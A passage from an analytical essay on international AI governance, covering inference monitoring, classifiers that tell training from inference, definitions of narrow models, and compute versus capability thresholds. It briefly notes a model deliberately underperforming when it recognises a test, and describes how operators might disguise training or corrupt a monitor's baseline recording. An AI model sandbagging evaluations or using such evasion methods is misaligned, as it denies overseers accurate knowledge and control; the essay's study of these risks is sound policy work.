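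That readiness assumes a cooperative provider and users of no more than moderate skill. Ansari found no method adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, which is the case that matters most between rival governments. Supervisors would also have to read a lot of innocent material. Someone improving a training method and a programmer at a bank both ask for help with code, and a monitor that tried to tell them apart might expose the bank's trade secrets. Each government could monitor at home and send only alerts abroad, but its rivals would then have to trust it to report honestly.

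**Approved-model lists.** Barnett suggests checking that chips run only models that the authorities consider safe. A protected area of a chip could certify which model produced an answer without revealing the question. Ansari thinks providers could offer this certification within two or three years, but says that using cryptography instead of trusted hardware needs much more research. Fine-tuning complicates any such list because it changes the weights. The authorities would have to approve each fine-tuned version or allow some changes without review, though even a small change can remove a model's safeguards.

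**Reserving very large inference.** An international body could have the sole right to run inference jobs that use more than a set amount of computation. It would accept difficult problems from states and firms and return the answers. Ordinary users would notice little, but a drug company with a hard problem would have to show it to the body. Supervisors would also have to recognise when thousands of small requests, perhaps spread across several accounts and providers, belonged to one job. Otherwise the rule would mainly catch people who made no effort to avoid it.

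Any of these methods would require control over the places where models run. Barnett warns that containing a dangerous model would mean monitoring even small clusters that could run it, which may be prohibitively difficult. The restrictions would therefore work best for models whose weights are still private.

### Telling training from inference

An agreement that limits training but permits inference needs a way to tell them apart, since the same chips can do both. Under the MIRI draft, if the technical body could not rule out that chips were doing forbidden work, their owner would have to switch them off. If the body could not tell inference from training, people would therefore lose services that the draft is meant to preserve.

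The distinction between training and running a model has a physical basis. Working out how to adjust a model's weights takes about twice as many operations as running the model forwards, and with the methods of 2025, training also needs much faster connections between chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that slower cables could let chips serve users but not train models. This would be harder with the largest models, because even to run them, the chips that share a single copy need fast connections.

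Researchers have also tried to detect training from how chips behave. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, the paper's classifier distinguished training from other work 98.2% of the time.

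The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% on types of disguise it had not seen before, but ranged from 43% to 87% on the hardest cases. It detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, which is encouraging because large runs need many. But the researchers tested no more than eight chips together and assumed that the operator could not falsify the readings.

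False alarms would also be a problem. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. At that rate, inspectors checking 10,000 such runs would have about 300 false alarms to investigate. Setting the classifier to flag only clearer cases would reduce that number, but it would then miss more real training.

Measuring a chip with an external sensor avoids relying on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the electrical current of chips running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. After they trained it on disguised examples, it detected training workloads at least 99% of the time for three of the four disguises tested.

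*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar sensor but trained its monitor only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on each of 10,000 chips would still raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

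Kimpson's method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If an operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of failure. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, and probably repeat it whenever the operator introduced a new model. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could also rerun some of the operator's declared jobs and compare the results.

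These experiments suggest that inspectors can tell ordinary training from inference fairly reliably, at least at small scale and when they control the sensors. Ansari warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge, and reinforcement learning already makes the distinction less clear.

Ord describes a more extreme case, based on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program played 25,000 games against itself, using a long search to improve on the model's initial choice of each move. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that it could play better without searching. It repeated this process many times. A developer could do something similar with a language model by running it at length on hard problems and training a new model on its best answers. A monitor would correctly classify the part that used the most computation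 as inference, and the training that followed might be small enough to need no approval.

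## Narrow models

Most proposals to restrict general models would leave narrow systems alone, such as AlphaGo Zero, which can only play Go. Under MAGIC, everyone outside the consortium could still develop narrow models. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress on general models "while still allowing safe and beneficial narrow AI models to be created". In *Keep the Future Human*, the essay that contains *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) thinks people could get almost everything they want from narrow systems and general ones of limited ability. Supporters of a ban usually point to these permitted systems when asked how it would affect medicine or road safety.

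The provisional pairing matched narrow models with tracers, the clearest safe case in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report found no safety reason to limit work with tracers. Research reactors came next, as the consultants thought a country could run a dozen or more under licence without real danger because they would produce too little material for a bomb.

Tracers and small reactors were safe because their material was too little, or too hard to convert, to help a bomb-maker. Their safety did not come from being specialised, since an enrichment plant also does only one thing and the consultants put it on the dangerous side. A narrow model is limited in scope, which is a different kind of limit. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence can reasonably treat that limit as a safeguard, since superintelligence has to be general, but someone who fears an engineered pathogen cannot, because one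 skill may be enough.

### Four ways to define a narrow model

Aguirre uses the simplest definition, calling a model narrow if its developer deliberately trained it for one task or a small set of tasks, so that a new task requires retraining. It is not always obvious what counts as one task. Some people call language models narrow because they learn mainly by predicting the next word. Aguirre thinks this is misleading, because predicting text well takes many different abilities.

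A second definition classifies models by how they are trained. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) describe task-specific systems as learning from examples with the right answers attached, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. General models learn by self-supervision, in which the model is trained to fill in hidden parts of the data. An inspector with access to the code and data could check which method a developer used. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers build some self-supervised systems for a single task. A model that learns to fill gaps in protein sequences would be one.

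Regulators can also classify models by training compute and output. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, the European Commission concluded that it could not define general-purpose AI (GPAI) models precisely, so it uses an indicator that covers models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It included language because models that generate it can usually do a wider range of tasks, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. However, a model above 10^23 FLOP that only transcribes speech, sharpens images, forecasts the weather or plays games falls outside the rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), while a smaller model can fall inside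 them if it has broad abilities.

The EU indicator is therefore a stand-in for a fourth definition, which depends on what the model can do outside its field. The AI Act refers to "significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that nobody has defined significant generality, so firms have to assess their own models. Aguirre's version depends on whether a model can do tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and whether it can readily learn new ones. This definition is the closest of the four to the 1946 test because it ignores what the developer intended. Its drawback is that regulators can apply it only once a model exists, whereas a limit on training has to work beforehand.

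Few governments have settled on any of these. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only five of twenty binding instruments define the technology they govern. Most of the definitions describe what a model produces, and few capture generality. The two instruments that combine a definition with a numerical trigger set different thresholds, so a model whose training compute falls between them counts as a systemic risk in the European Union but falls outside South Korea's category. The paper concludes that tighter definitions that work across borders would bring countries closer together than any single new instrument would.

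### Aguirre's combination of three properties

Aguirre considers AI systems most dangerous when they combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and does not simply divide them into narrow and general. Aguirre reads AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as standing for these three properties.

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it meets the fourth definition above. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. The rules get stricter as a system gains more of these properties.

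| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on major harm |
| 4 | Over 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

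A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. Tiers 2 and 3 are forms of licensing by national authorities, and the scheme reserves nothing for an international body. Developers of systems strong in all three would also face strict liability, and so would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive, small or provably controllable.

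AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence and falls in tier 1. GPT-4, which Aguirre counts as general but not expert or autonomous, is also in tier 1. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. If it drives as well as an expert, it would seem to have two of the properties and belong in tier 2, although Aguirre treats it as an ordinary case that needs no extra liability.

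The scheme explains why AlphaFold and a capable autonomous agent deserve different rules even if both outperform experts. It is less convincing as a stable boundary, because the three properties tend to increase together. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. The leading models of 2026 may already be in tier 3. Claude leads part of Anthropic's research only under human supervision, but a system also counts as autonomous if someone could easily run it without supervision.

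The scheme also puts some dangerous narrow systems in too low a tier. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. That is sensible, but it means giving up the idea that the combination of properties determines the risk.

### Exemptions in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues relies on exemptions rather than a definition of "narrow", which is not among the 20 terms defined in its second article. The technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. An exempted project could go above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where other developers would need written consent, its approval would be presumed.

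Either the United States or China could veto an exemption, and each has carmakers and drug companies that compete with the other's. *Article IV*, another version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead requires two-thirds of the Executive Council to vote for each exemption. This guards better against careless approvals. The veto rule is better for small countries whose projects interest nobody on the Council, because an exemption stands unless someone objects.

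The exemption clause mentions the 10^24 limit and the approval band but not the separate 10^23 limit on further training. A developer of medical software may well start from an existing general model, and would need to know whether an exemption lifts that limit too.

Aguirre expects that developers facing a cap on training compute might spend half their allowance on a general model and half on making it excellent in one field. The MIRI draft would cap the second stage at a tenth of its main limit, so developers who wanted this split would have to apply for an exemption or do most of the work in pre-training.

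Most narrow models would not need an exemption. Aguirre puts AlphaFold's training compute at about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, or roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is a fiftieth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. For now, an agreement gives up little by promising to leave narrow models free, and the exemptions matter only for the few that need very large training runs.

### Four hard cases

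The table applies the four definitions to systems that are hard to classify.

| System | Advertised task | Training method | EU indicator | Ability outside its field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | Narrow | Depends on the method | Narrow | Narrow |
| Coding model made from a general one | Narrow | General | General above 10^23 FLOP | General |
| Driving system with very large compute | Narrow | Depends on the method | Narrow unless it also generates language, or images or video from text | Probably narrow |
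| General model told to do one job | Narrow | General | General above 10^23 FLOP | General |

**A protein-design model** proposes new proteins, which could be medicines or toxins. It is narrow under nearly every definition, but that does not make it safe. Some of these models could meet the 1946 test if it were applied to biology, by solving one of the main problems facing someone who wanted a biological weapon.

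The United States once had a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Biden's 2023 order set it at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold, as Clark recorded in a newsletter at the time. A model the size of AlphaFold would still have fallen below it. AlphaFold used a five-hundredth of the threshold amount, which a single H100 could compute in a little over two days at the usual rate.

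No compute threshold can therefore control such models. Governments would have to name the hazardous fields and control the training data, the publication of weights, or the laboratories that make the proteins. An international body could hold the most dangerous models, but a rival version trained in two days on one chip would be hard to detect.

A coding model is usually a general model with extra training. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a general model does not make it narrow, because it still relies on the broad representation it learned first. Under the EU guidance that Orrick summarises, a company similarly can't turn its own general model into a narrow one by specialising it.

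Aguirre is more permissive and lists advanced coding assistants among the "tools" that should stay available, provided people keep guaranteed control of them. That condition matters because a model sold only for writing code could do much of the work that the research restrictions are meant to prevent. Even a model trained from scratch only on code would be a poor candidate for exemption.

Driving systems are the strongest case for exempting some narrow models from the limit. Aguirre notes that small models can drive fairly reliably, but that the reliability people expect of a car requires extensive knowledge of the world. A developer might therefore want to use 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could perform in about 12 days.

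The run would be ten times over the limit and lawful only because of its purpose. The consultants of 1946 wanted to avoid making inspectors determine what a permitted plant was for. Inspectors could instead check the training data, since a model that has seen only road footage and steering commands is unlikely to learn to write software. This check becomes less reliable as the developer adds text so that the car can read signs, follow spoken directions and reason about unusual events. At some point the car would contain a general model, but no one could identify that point precisely.

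A general model told to do one job, such as answering questions about train times, is still a general model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict what customers ask, though people may find ways around the restriction. Anyone who has the weights can change the instructions. Instructions therefore don't meet the standard the consultants wanted for power reactors, which was that operators could not readily convert them to a dangerous form.

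The hospital in the earlier example would not qualify either, because its record-summarising system is a fine-tuned general model. The system would still be allowed because the MIRI draft permits people to run existing models and do small amounts of further training. Many everyday uses that sound narrow depend on those permissions, so a government that wants to protect these uses should not rely on an exemption for narrow models.

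### Specialist work by general models

A decade ago, the most impressive AI systems in difficult fields were built specifically for them, as AlphaGo was for Go. General models have since taken over much specialist work, and they have advanced quickly in mathematics. In March 2025, Aguirre thought that OpenAI's o3, with tools, was possibly at expert level in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. The model had reportedly solved 25% of a set of problems that would take even excellent mathematicians substantial time.

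By 2026 general models were finding new results in cryptography without anyone having to build a narrow code-breaking system first. Examples include the attacks on HAWK and AES and the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December.

This makes the promise worth less than it was when AlphaFold was the typical example. If an agreement stopped the development of better general models, mathematicians could keep the ones they had, but being free to build narrow models would not give them the next improvement. The same would be true for scientists in other fields where general models now lead.

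Aguirre would reply that developers can devise a score for nearly any well-defined task and train a narrow system to do it better than people. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a program can check a formal proof. But a system that also read the literature, noticed a useful method in another branch of mathematics and chose worthwhile problems would need much of the breadth that the rule is meant to exclude. Narrow systems could probably replace general ones for tasks with a clear score, but would do worse where the hard part is deciding what to try.

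### Who would decide

No definition sorts the hard cases reliably, so someone would have to judge them one at a time. The consultants of 1946 expected this. They wanted the charter to list the clearly dangerous and clearly safe activities, and they thought the activities in between would be one of the most difficult problems. They distinguished changes to these lists that nations would have to approve, changes that a body such as the Security Council could settle, and changes that the Authority could make alone.

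An AI agreement could follow the same pattern. Its text could list weather forecasting, transcription and game playing as permitted, and treat any model that generates language as general. The technical body would decide the remaining cases. Reviewing only training runs above 10^22 FLOP would keep its caseload manageable, but it would miss small models in hazardous fields.

Wang and colleagues object to the whole approach, arguing that rules for general models rest on technical features such as compute, which are poor proxies for harm, and that governments should regulate uses and their effects instead. That is good advice for hiring software or legal drafting, where the harm appears in a known setting and a court can act afterwards. It helps less between rival states, which cannot see how the other uses a model and may not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

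Firms would have a strong incentive to describe general systems as narrow. The MIRI draft would strengthen that incentive, because the presumption of approval would make a medical label the quickest way through the middle band. A company could train a model on most of the internet and justify this by saying, truthfully, that doctors need broad knowledge. Inspectors would see the data but would still have to decide how much general text a medical model may be trained on.

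The EU's presumption of systemic risk instead puts the burden on the provider of a very large model, which has to rebut it. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence, and if the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait six months before asking again. An agreement could likewise presume that every training run above its limit produces a general model unless the developer proves otherwise from the code, the data and tests of the partly trained model.

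Such a presumption would delay some harmless projects, and the delay would most affect small firms and countries without experts to argue their case. It would also need a rule for combinations of models. Aguirre favours systems assembled from several limited models and ordinary software, so that people can monitor each part, and accepts that the whole might be highly general. If the technical body examined only single models, a developer could get approval for each part and then assemble a system that the body would have refused.

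## Measuring inputs or measuring capabilities

Regulators who presume that a very large training run produces a general model are using compute as evidence of what the model will be able to do. They could instead test the finished model, or regulate the company that made it regardless of what its models can do.

An input criterion depends on what goes into a model, such as compute, chips or money. The developer knows these quantities at least roughly before training begins. A capability criterion depends on what the finished model can do, such as helping someone design a pathogen. Testers can assess this only once there is a model to test. A company criterion covers a whole firm once its revenue, spending or total compute passes a threshold.

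Laws mostly use inputs, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, while the leading AI companies use capabilities in their own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Under each policy, a model that reaches a capability threshold needs stronger security and tighter controls on its release. Such promises are usually called "if-then commitments", which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes as requiring a developer to have certain protections ready if a model has a certain capability.

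*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves more scrutiny and what regulators can measure in practice. Capabilities indicate danger more directly than inputs do, but inputs are much easier to measure.

### Why inputs suit an agreement

Ansari gives three reasons why compute is a better target for regulation than data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect large training runs because the sites use a lot of power, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and anyone can count FLOP. A dangerous ability has no such outward signs, so nobody can tell from a satellite image whether a model can explain how to make a toxin.

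Scher and colleagues note that a numerical cap also prevents disputes over how to interpret a treaty's wording. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But that treaty capped the size of the explosion, which is a result rather than an input. Bomb designers could predict it fairly well, and seismologists abroad could estimate it afterwards, if imprecisely.

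AI developers have no comparable way to predict a dangerous ability, so Scher and colleagues limit compute even though they would prefer to limit capabilities. Their draft does define superintelligence by what it could do, as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But no tester could safely check whether a model met that definition, so in practice the draft relies on its limits on training.

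Governments use compute as a proxy for capabilities partly because a model could cause serious harm before anyone had established what it could do. Haydn Belfield adds in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that criminals could also steal the model before then.

At present, though, regulators mostly rely on developers to report their own compute. Ansari found that this was true of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, none of which had an independent technical way to check the figures. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that record FLOP, but the company designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator trying to cheat.

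Regulators also need a rule for what to count. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany Aguirre's essay, count every computation whose result could have changed a model's output. Taken literally, this would include the compute that went into a teacher model whose answers the developer used as training data. The principle is clear, but an inspector would need complete records for both models to apply it.

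### How well compute tracks danger

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, makes the best-known case against compute thresholds. It argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Hooker's point that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training FLOP. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who objected that a threshold encourages developers to keep their models just below the limit without making them less dangerous.

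Their own estimates show how much developers can reduce training compute. Enlarging an existing model saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train one from scratch. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to run a model usually makes up for using about 100 times less to train it.

In the same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that other evidence should decide what happens to them. Hooker's objection is much weaker against a filter, because the developer of a harmless model that it catches only has to go through an assessment. The objection still applies to dangerous models that the filter misses.

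*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that researchers clearly disagree about compute thresholds. Some favour them if governments design them well, some would avoid them altogether, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pre-training compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have become more important. As of September 2026, Ansari still considered compute a useful pre-screen at the training stage, which is close to Heim and Koessler's position.

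None of this justifies using compute as the final test, as a ban or an international monopoly would. Mistakes matter less when compute is only a filter, because someone examines each model afterwards. Under the MIRI draft, a developer who wanted to train a weak model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have no later chance to show that it was harmless, unless the technical body granted an exemption. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of harmless models because they think a limit set too high would be far worse.

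Capabilities are also an imperfect proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that a capability threshold does not specify how likely or severe a harm would be. A model that could help make a pathogen is less dangerous when it runs on a secured server than when anyone can download it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to deal with this for misuse by estimating expected harm directly. Assessors would write representative scenarios, estimate the harm without AI, and then estimate how much AI adds. The second estimate would draw on benchmark scores and the conditions under which the developer releases the model. Expected harm is the right thing to estimate, but two rival governments would have to agree on every scenario and every estimate, which would be far harder than agreeing on a count of FLOP.

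Judging each model by the risk it adds to a baseline, as many developers increasingly do, has a related problem. If the baseline is whatever models are already available, it rises with each release. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. To prevent this, an agreement would have to fix the baseline at a particular date.

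### Errors in capability tests

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, quickly become less useful. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, was until recently one of the main tests of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate their scores. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which would make scores too low. An agreement that used a benchmark as its limit would need a supply of fresh, secret problems, and rival states would have to trust whoever kept them.

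A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose. Testers would struggle to tell this from a real lack of ability, because the score would look the same.

A more ordinary error is under-elicitation, in which a test misses what a model could do with better prompting, more tools, more time or some extra training. A tester may ask a question once and record a failure, while a determined user tries a hundred phrasings and gives the model a compiler and a search engine. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A tester who stopped after spending $100 on each version might have found nothing and concluded that the model was safe.

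Success in a capability test is much better evidence than failure, because a model that builds a working attack has the ability to do so, while a model may fail only because the test was poor. Regulators can therefore use these tests with some confidence to add a model to a restricted list, but they should be slower to use them to clear one.

Testers also need access to the model. The UK institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Ansari notes that this avoids relying on a FLOP figure that goes out of date, but only while developers volunteer. A government that keeps a model for its military would have little reason to give a rival's testers access, and the testers could not examine a model they did not know existed.

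### Rules for whole companies

Regulators often decide who has to comply based on the size of a business. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions that US law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping duties. The AI laws of California and New York set much higher revenue thresholds.

The usual debate is whether to regulate models or their uses, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds serious objections to both. It adds that rules on uses, which supporters recommend as lighter, can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so. A rule that applies to whole companies avoids classifying each model or use. It can also cover experiments, unreleased teacher models and several training runs that would each fall below a threshold.

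The most developed company-level proposals come from people around the AI Futures Project, and they measure how a firm divides its compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for improving AI, for safety research and for serving customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. Lifland argues that governments need these reports even to enforce rules that never mention compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally, because a company could evade nearly any such rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

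*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the reports would work. Each company would keep a database of all the GPU-hours it used, including details such as the type of chip and the type of work. Auditors would adjust for differences between chips and separate work on capabilities from everything else. In the paper's example, a company spends 66% of its compute on improving capabilities without limits. Under the proposed limits, it spends 20% on improving capabilities, and 51% goes to customers.

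They concede that the basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a firm with 100,000 H100s could still misreport 6,000 of them. At the usual rate, those chips could do about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is 180 times the threshold for a ban in the MIRI draft. That error is tolerable in a rule meant to slow a company down, but far too large for one meant to stop a single dangerous training run.

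Company criteria also miss small developers, and a revenue test misses a government laboratory that sells nothing. Because these criteria identify firms rather than activities, an international body that knew a firm was large would still need to know which of its projects to take over.

### Mixed designs

Most serious proposals now combine criteria. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the compute threshold creates only a presumption, and officials can also judge a model by benchmarks and other technical indicators. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the Commission can add to these benchmarks and indicators as technology changes.

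An early draft of California's SB 1047, from May 2024, combined inputs and capabilities in another way. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered models trained with enough compute that a reasonable person would expect them to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. This threshold would have fallen automatically as methods improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would have reached about 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, and at ten times a year it would have reached 10^24. But it depended on developers' predictions about their own models, and developers would benefit from guessing low. Legislators replaced it with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked in his veto message whether regulation should depend on cost and computation at all, or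 on a system's actual risks.

A threshold can also rise automatically. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which examines options for British regulation, suggests covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the highest-compute model at the time, with user numbers or dangerous capabilities as possible further criteria. This would keep regulators' attention on the leading developers. It would not suit a rule meant to keep a particular capability out of reach, because a model would no longer be covered once someone else had trained one with more than ten times the compute.

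A published index could be the trigger instead. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Later that month, a LessWrong contributor, ptd (2026), proposed in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that companies commit to devoting a quarter of their compute to safety by the time a model reaches 205.

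The choice of 205 shows how rough such figures are. The post starts from the most damaging AI attack so far, which it puts at $3 billion to $6 billion, when the strongest public model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. It then assumes that the danger doubles with every five points, so a rise from 169 to 205 would multiply the damage by about 147, to between $440 billion and $880 billion. That range includes the post's figure of $700 billion for the Chernobyl disaster. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate.

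An index is public, easy to understand, and stays meaningful when training methods improve. It is also an average, so a model could be weak overall and still be excellent at virology. Companies now compete for high scores, but if duties were attached to the score, a company just below the 205 threshold would have a reason to hold its model back in the tests. Every government whose companies were near the threshold would put pressure on the organisation that publishes the index.

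*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a way to reduce the problem with averages. A regulator could use several triggers, any one of which would be sufficient, with one for general capability and others for particular fields of risk. This would catch the virology model but require a reliable test in every hazardous field.

Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) that AI development can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Limits on inputs meet that standard more easily than limits on capabilities. Two auditors who examine the same complete compute log should reach similar totals, whereas two testers can get very different results from the same model if one of them tries harder. A workable rule might therefore restrict compute once AI reaches a specified capability, as ptd's proposal does. A disputed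 test would affect when the restriction began, but inspectors could still verify whether a company was obeying it.

### Two models sorted by each rule

Suppose a small firm with $20 million in yearly revenue uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model on a larger model's outputs. The model scores 175 on the Epoch index and can build working attacks on browsers. A company with $2 billion in revenue uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a training run that goes badly, and its model scores 140 and cannot build such attacks. The table includes a hypothetical index trigger of 160 points.

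| Rule | Cheap, capable model | Expensive, weak model | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's training limits | Needs approval | Banned | Before training |
| EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Before training |
| Company revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Covered | Before training |
| Expected performance, as in the SB 1047 draft | Covered if the firm foresaw its ability | Covered | Before training, as a prediction |
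| Index trigger at 160 points | Covered | Not covered | After training |
| Test for attacks on browsers | Covered if the test is good enough | Not covered | After training |
| Test only for models above 10^25 FLOP | Never tested | Tested, then probably cleared | After training |

Most of the rules that can be applied before training treat the weak model more strictly than the capable one. The last row shows that adding a test does not solve this if compute determines which models are tested. The test clears the weak model, but nobody tests the dangerous one.

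The MIRI draft does better than the EU threshold here because its approval band begins at a lower level of compute. If the small firm applied for approval, inspectors would see its training data and could pause the run if the partly trained model showed worrying abilities. But a dishonest firm could do the run in a year on sixteen H100s, which is within the draft's limit on unmonitored chips. If regulators multiplied the firm's compute by ten to account for the larger model that its own model learned from, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, the total would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft would ban a run of that size, but it is only half the EU threshold.

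The two models are extreme cases. Among developers using similar methods at the same time, more compute generally produces a better model, and compute thresholds rely on this pattern. But cheap, capable models become more common as methods improve. An expensive, weak model mainly hurts the company that paid for it, although a ban would have stopped that company from trying.

### Choosing a criterion for a reserved activity

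Suppose only an international body were allowed to develop models able to build such attacks, and testers decided which models those were. The small firm would break the rule without knowing it as soon as its model could build one. If the firm reported the test result honestly, the body could take over the model, but it could not confirm that nobody had kept a copy.

The consultants of 1946 wanted the operation itself to be illegal, so that nobody had to argue about motives. A capability criterion would make an operation's legality depend on its outcome, which neither the operator nor an inspector could know at the start. States could not honestly promise to prevent an activity that they could identify only afterwards. The line between reserved and permitted development therefore has to depend on something known in advance, and compute is the best available candidate despite its faults. Licensing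 has a similar logic, although a licence can also have later conditions. An article in Lawfare describes a system in which a developer would need one licence before starting frontier development and would have to meet further requirements during training and deployment to keep it.

Capability tests can still help set the compute limit. Article XIII of the MIRI draft provides for evaluations of models from its approval band, and Scher and colleagues expect the results to help the technical body adjust its FLOP limits. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP began to pass tests that had previously required 10^25, the body would know that its limit had become too loose, without relying on a disputed estimate of algorithmic progress. Since a model's failure on a test proves less than its success, the body should be quicker to lower the limit after a success than to raise it after a series of failures.

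The international body can also use tests to decide who may use a model it has already developed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that current thresholds specify what developers must do as capability rises but largely leave open who may then obtain that capability. It proposes access tiers based on the same thresholds and evaluations. A testing mistake would do less damage here than in a decision to publish weights, because the body would still hold the weights and could withdraw access.

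## A single consortium with exclusive rights

The most direct way to reserve advanced AI development is to give one international body the sole right to do it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed such a body, called MAGIC, in October 2023, shortly before the first AI safety summit, held in Britain. Later designs keep the joint project but differ on how much AI development to reserve for it.

### MAGIC

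MAGIC would be a single, heavily guarded facility in a neutral place, where leading researchers from the member states would work. Nobody else could train models above a set amount of compute, and member states would require cloud providers to refuse any larger run. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because the providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. They overlook companies such as Google and Meta, which train on their own hardware. For the longer term, the paper proposes a directory of AI chips, and export controls against states that stay out or break the rules.

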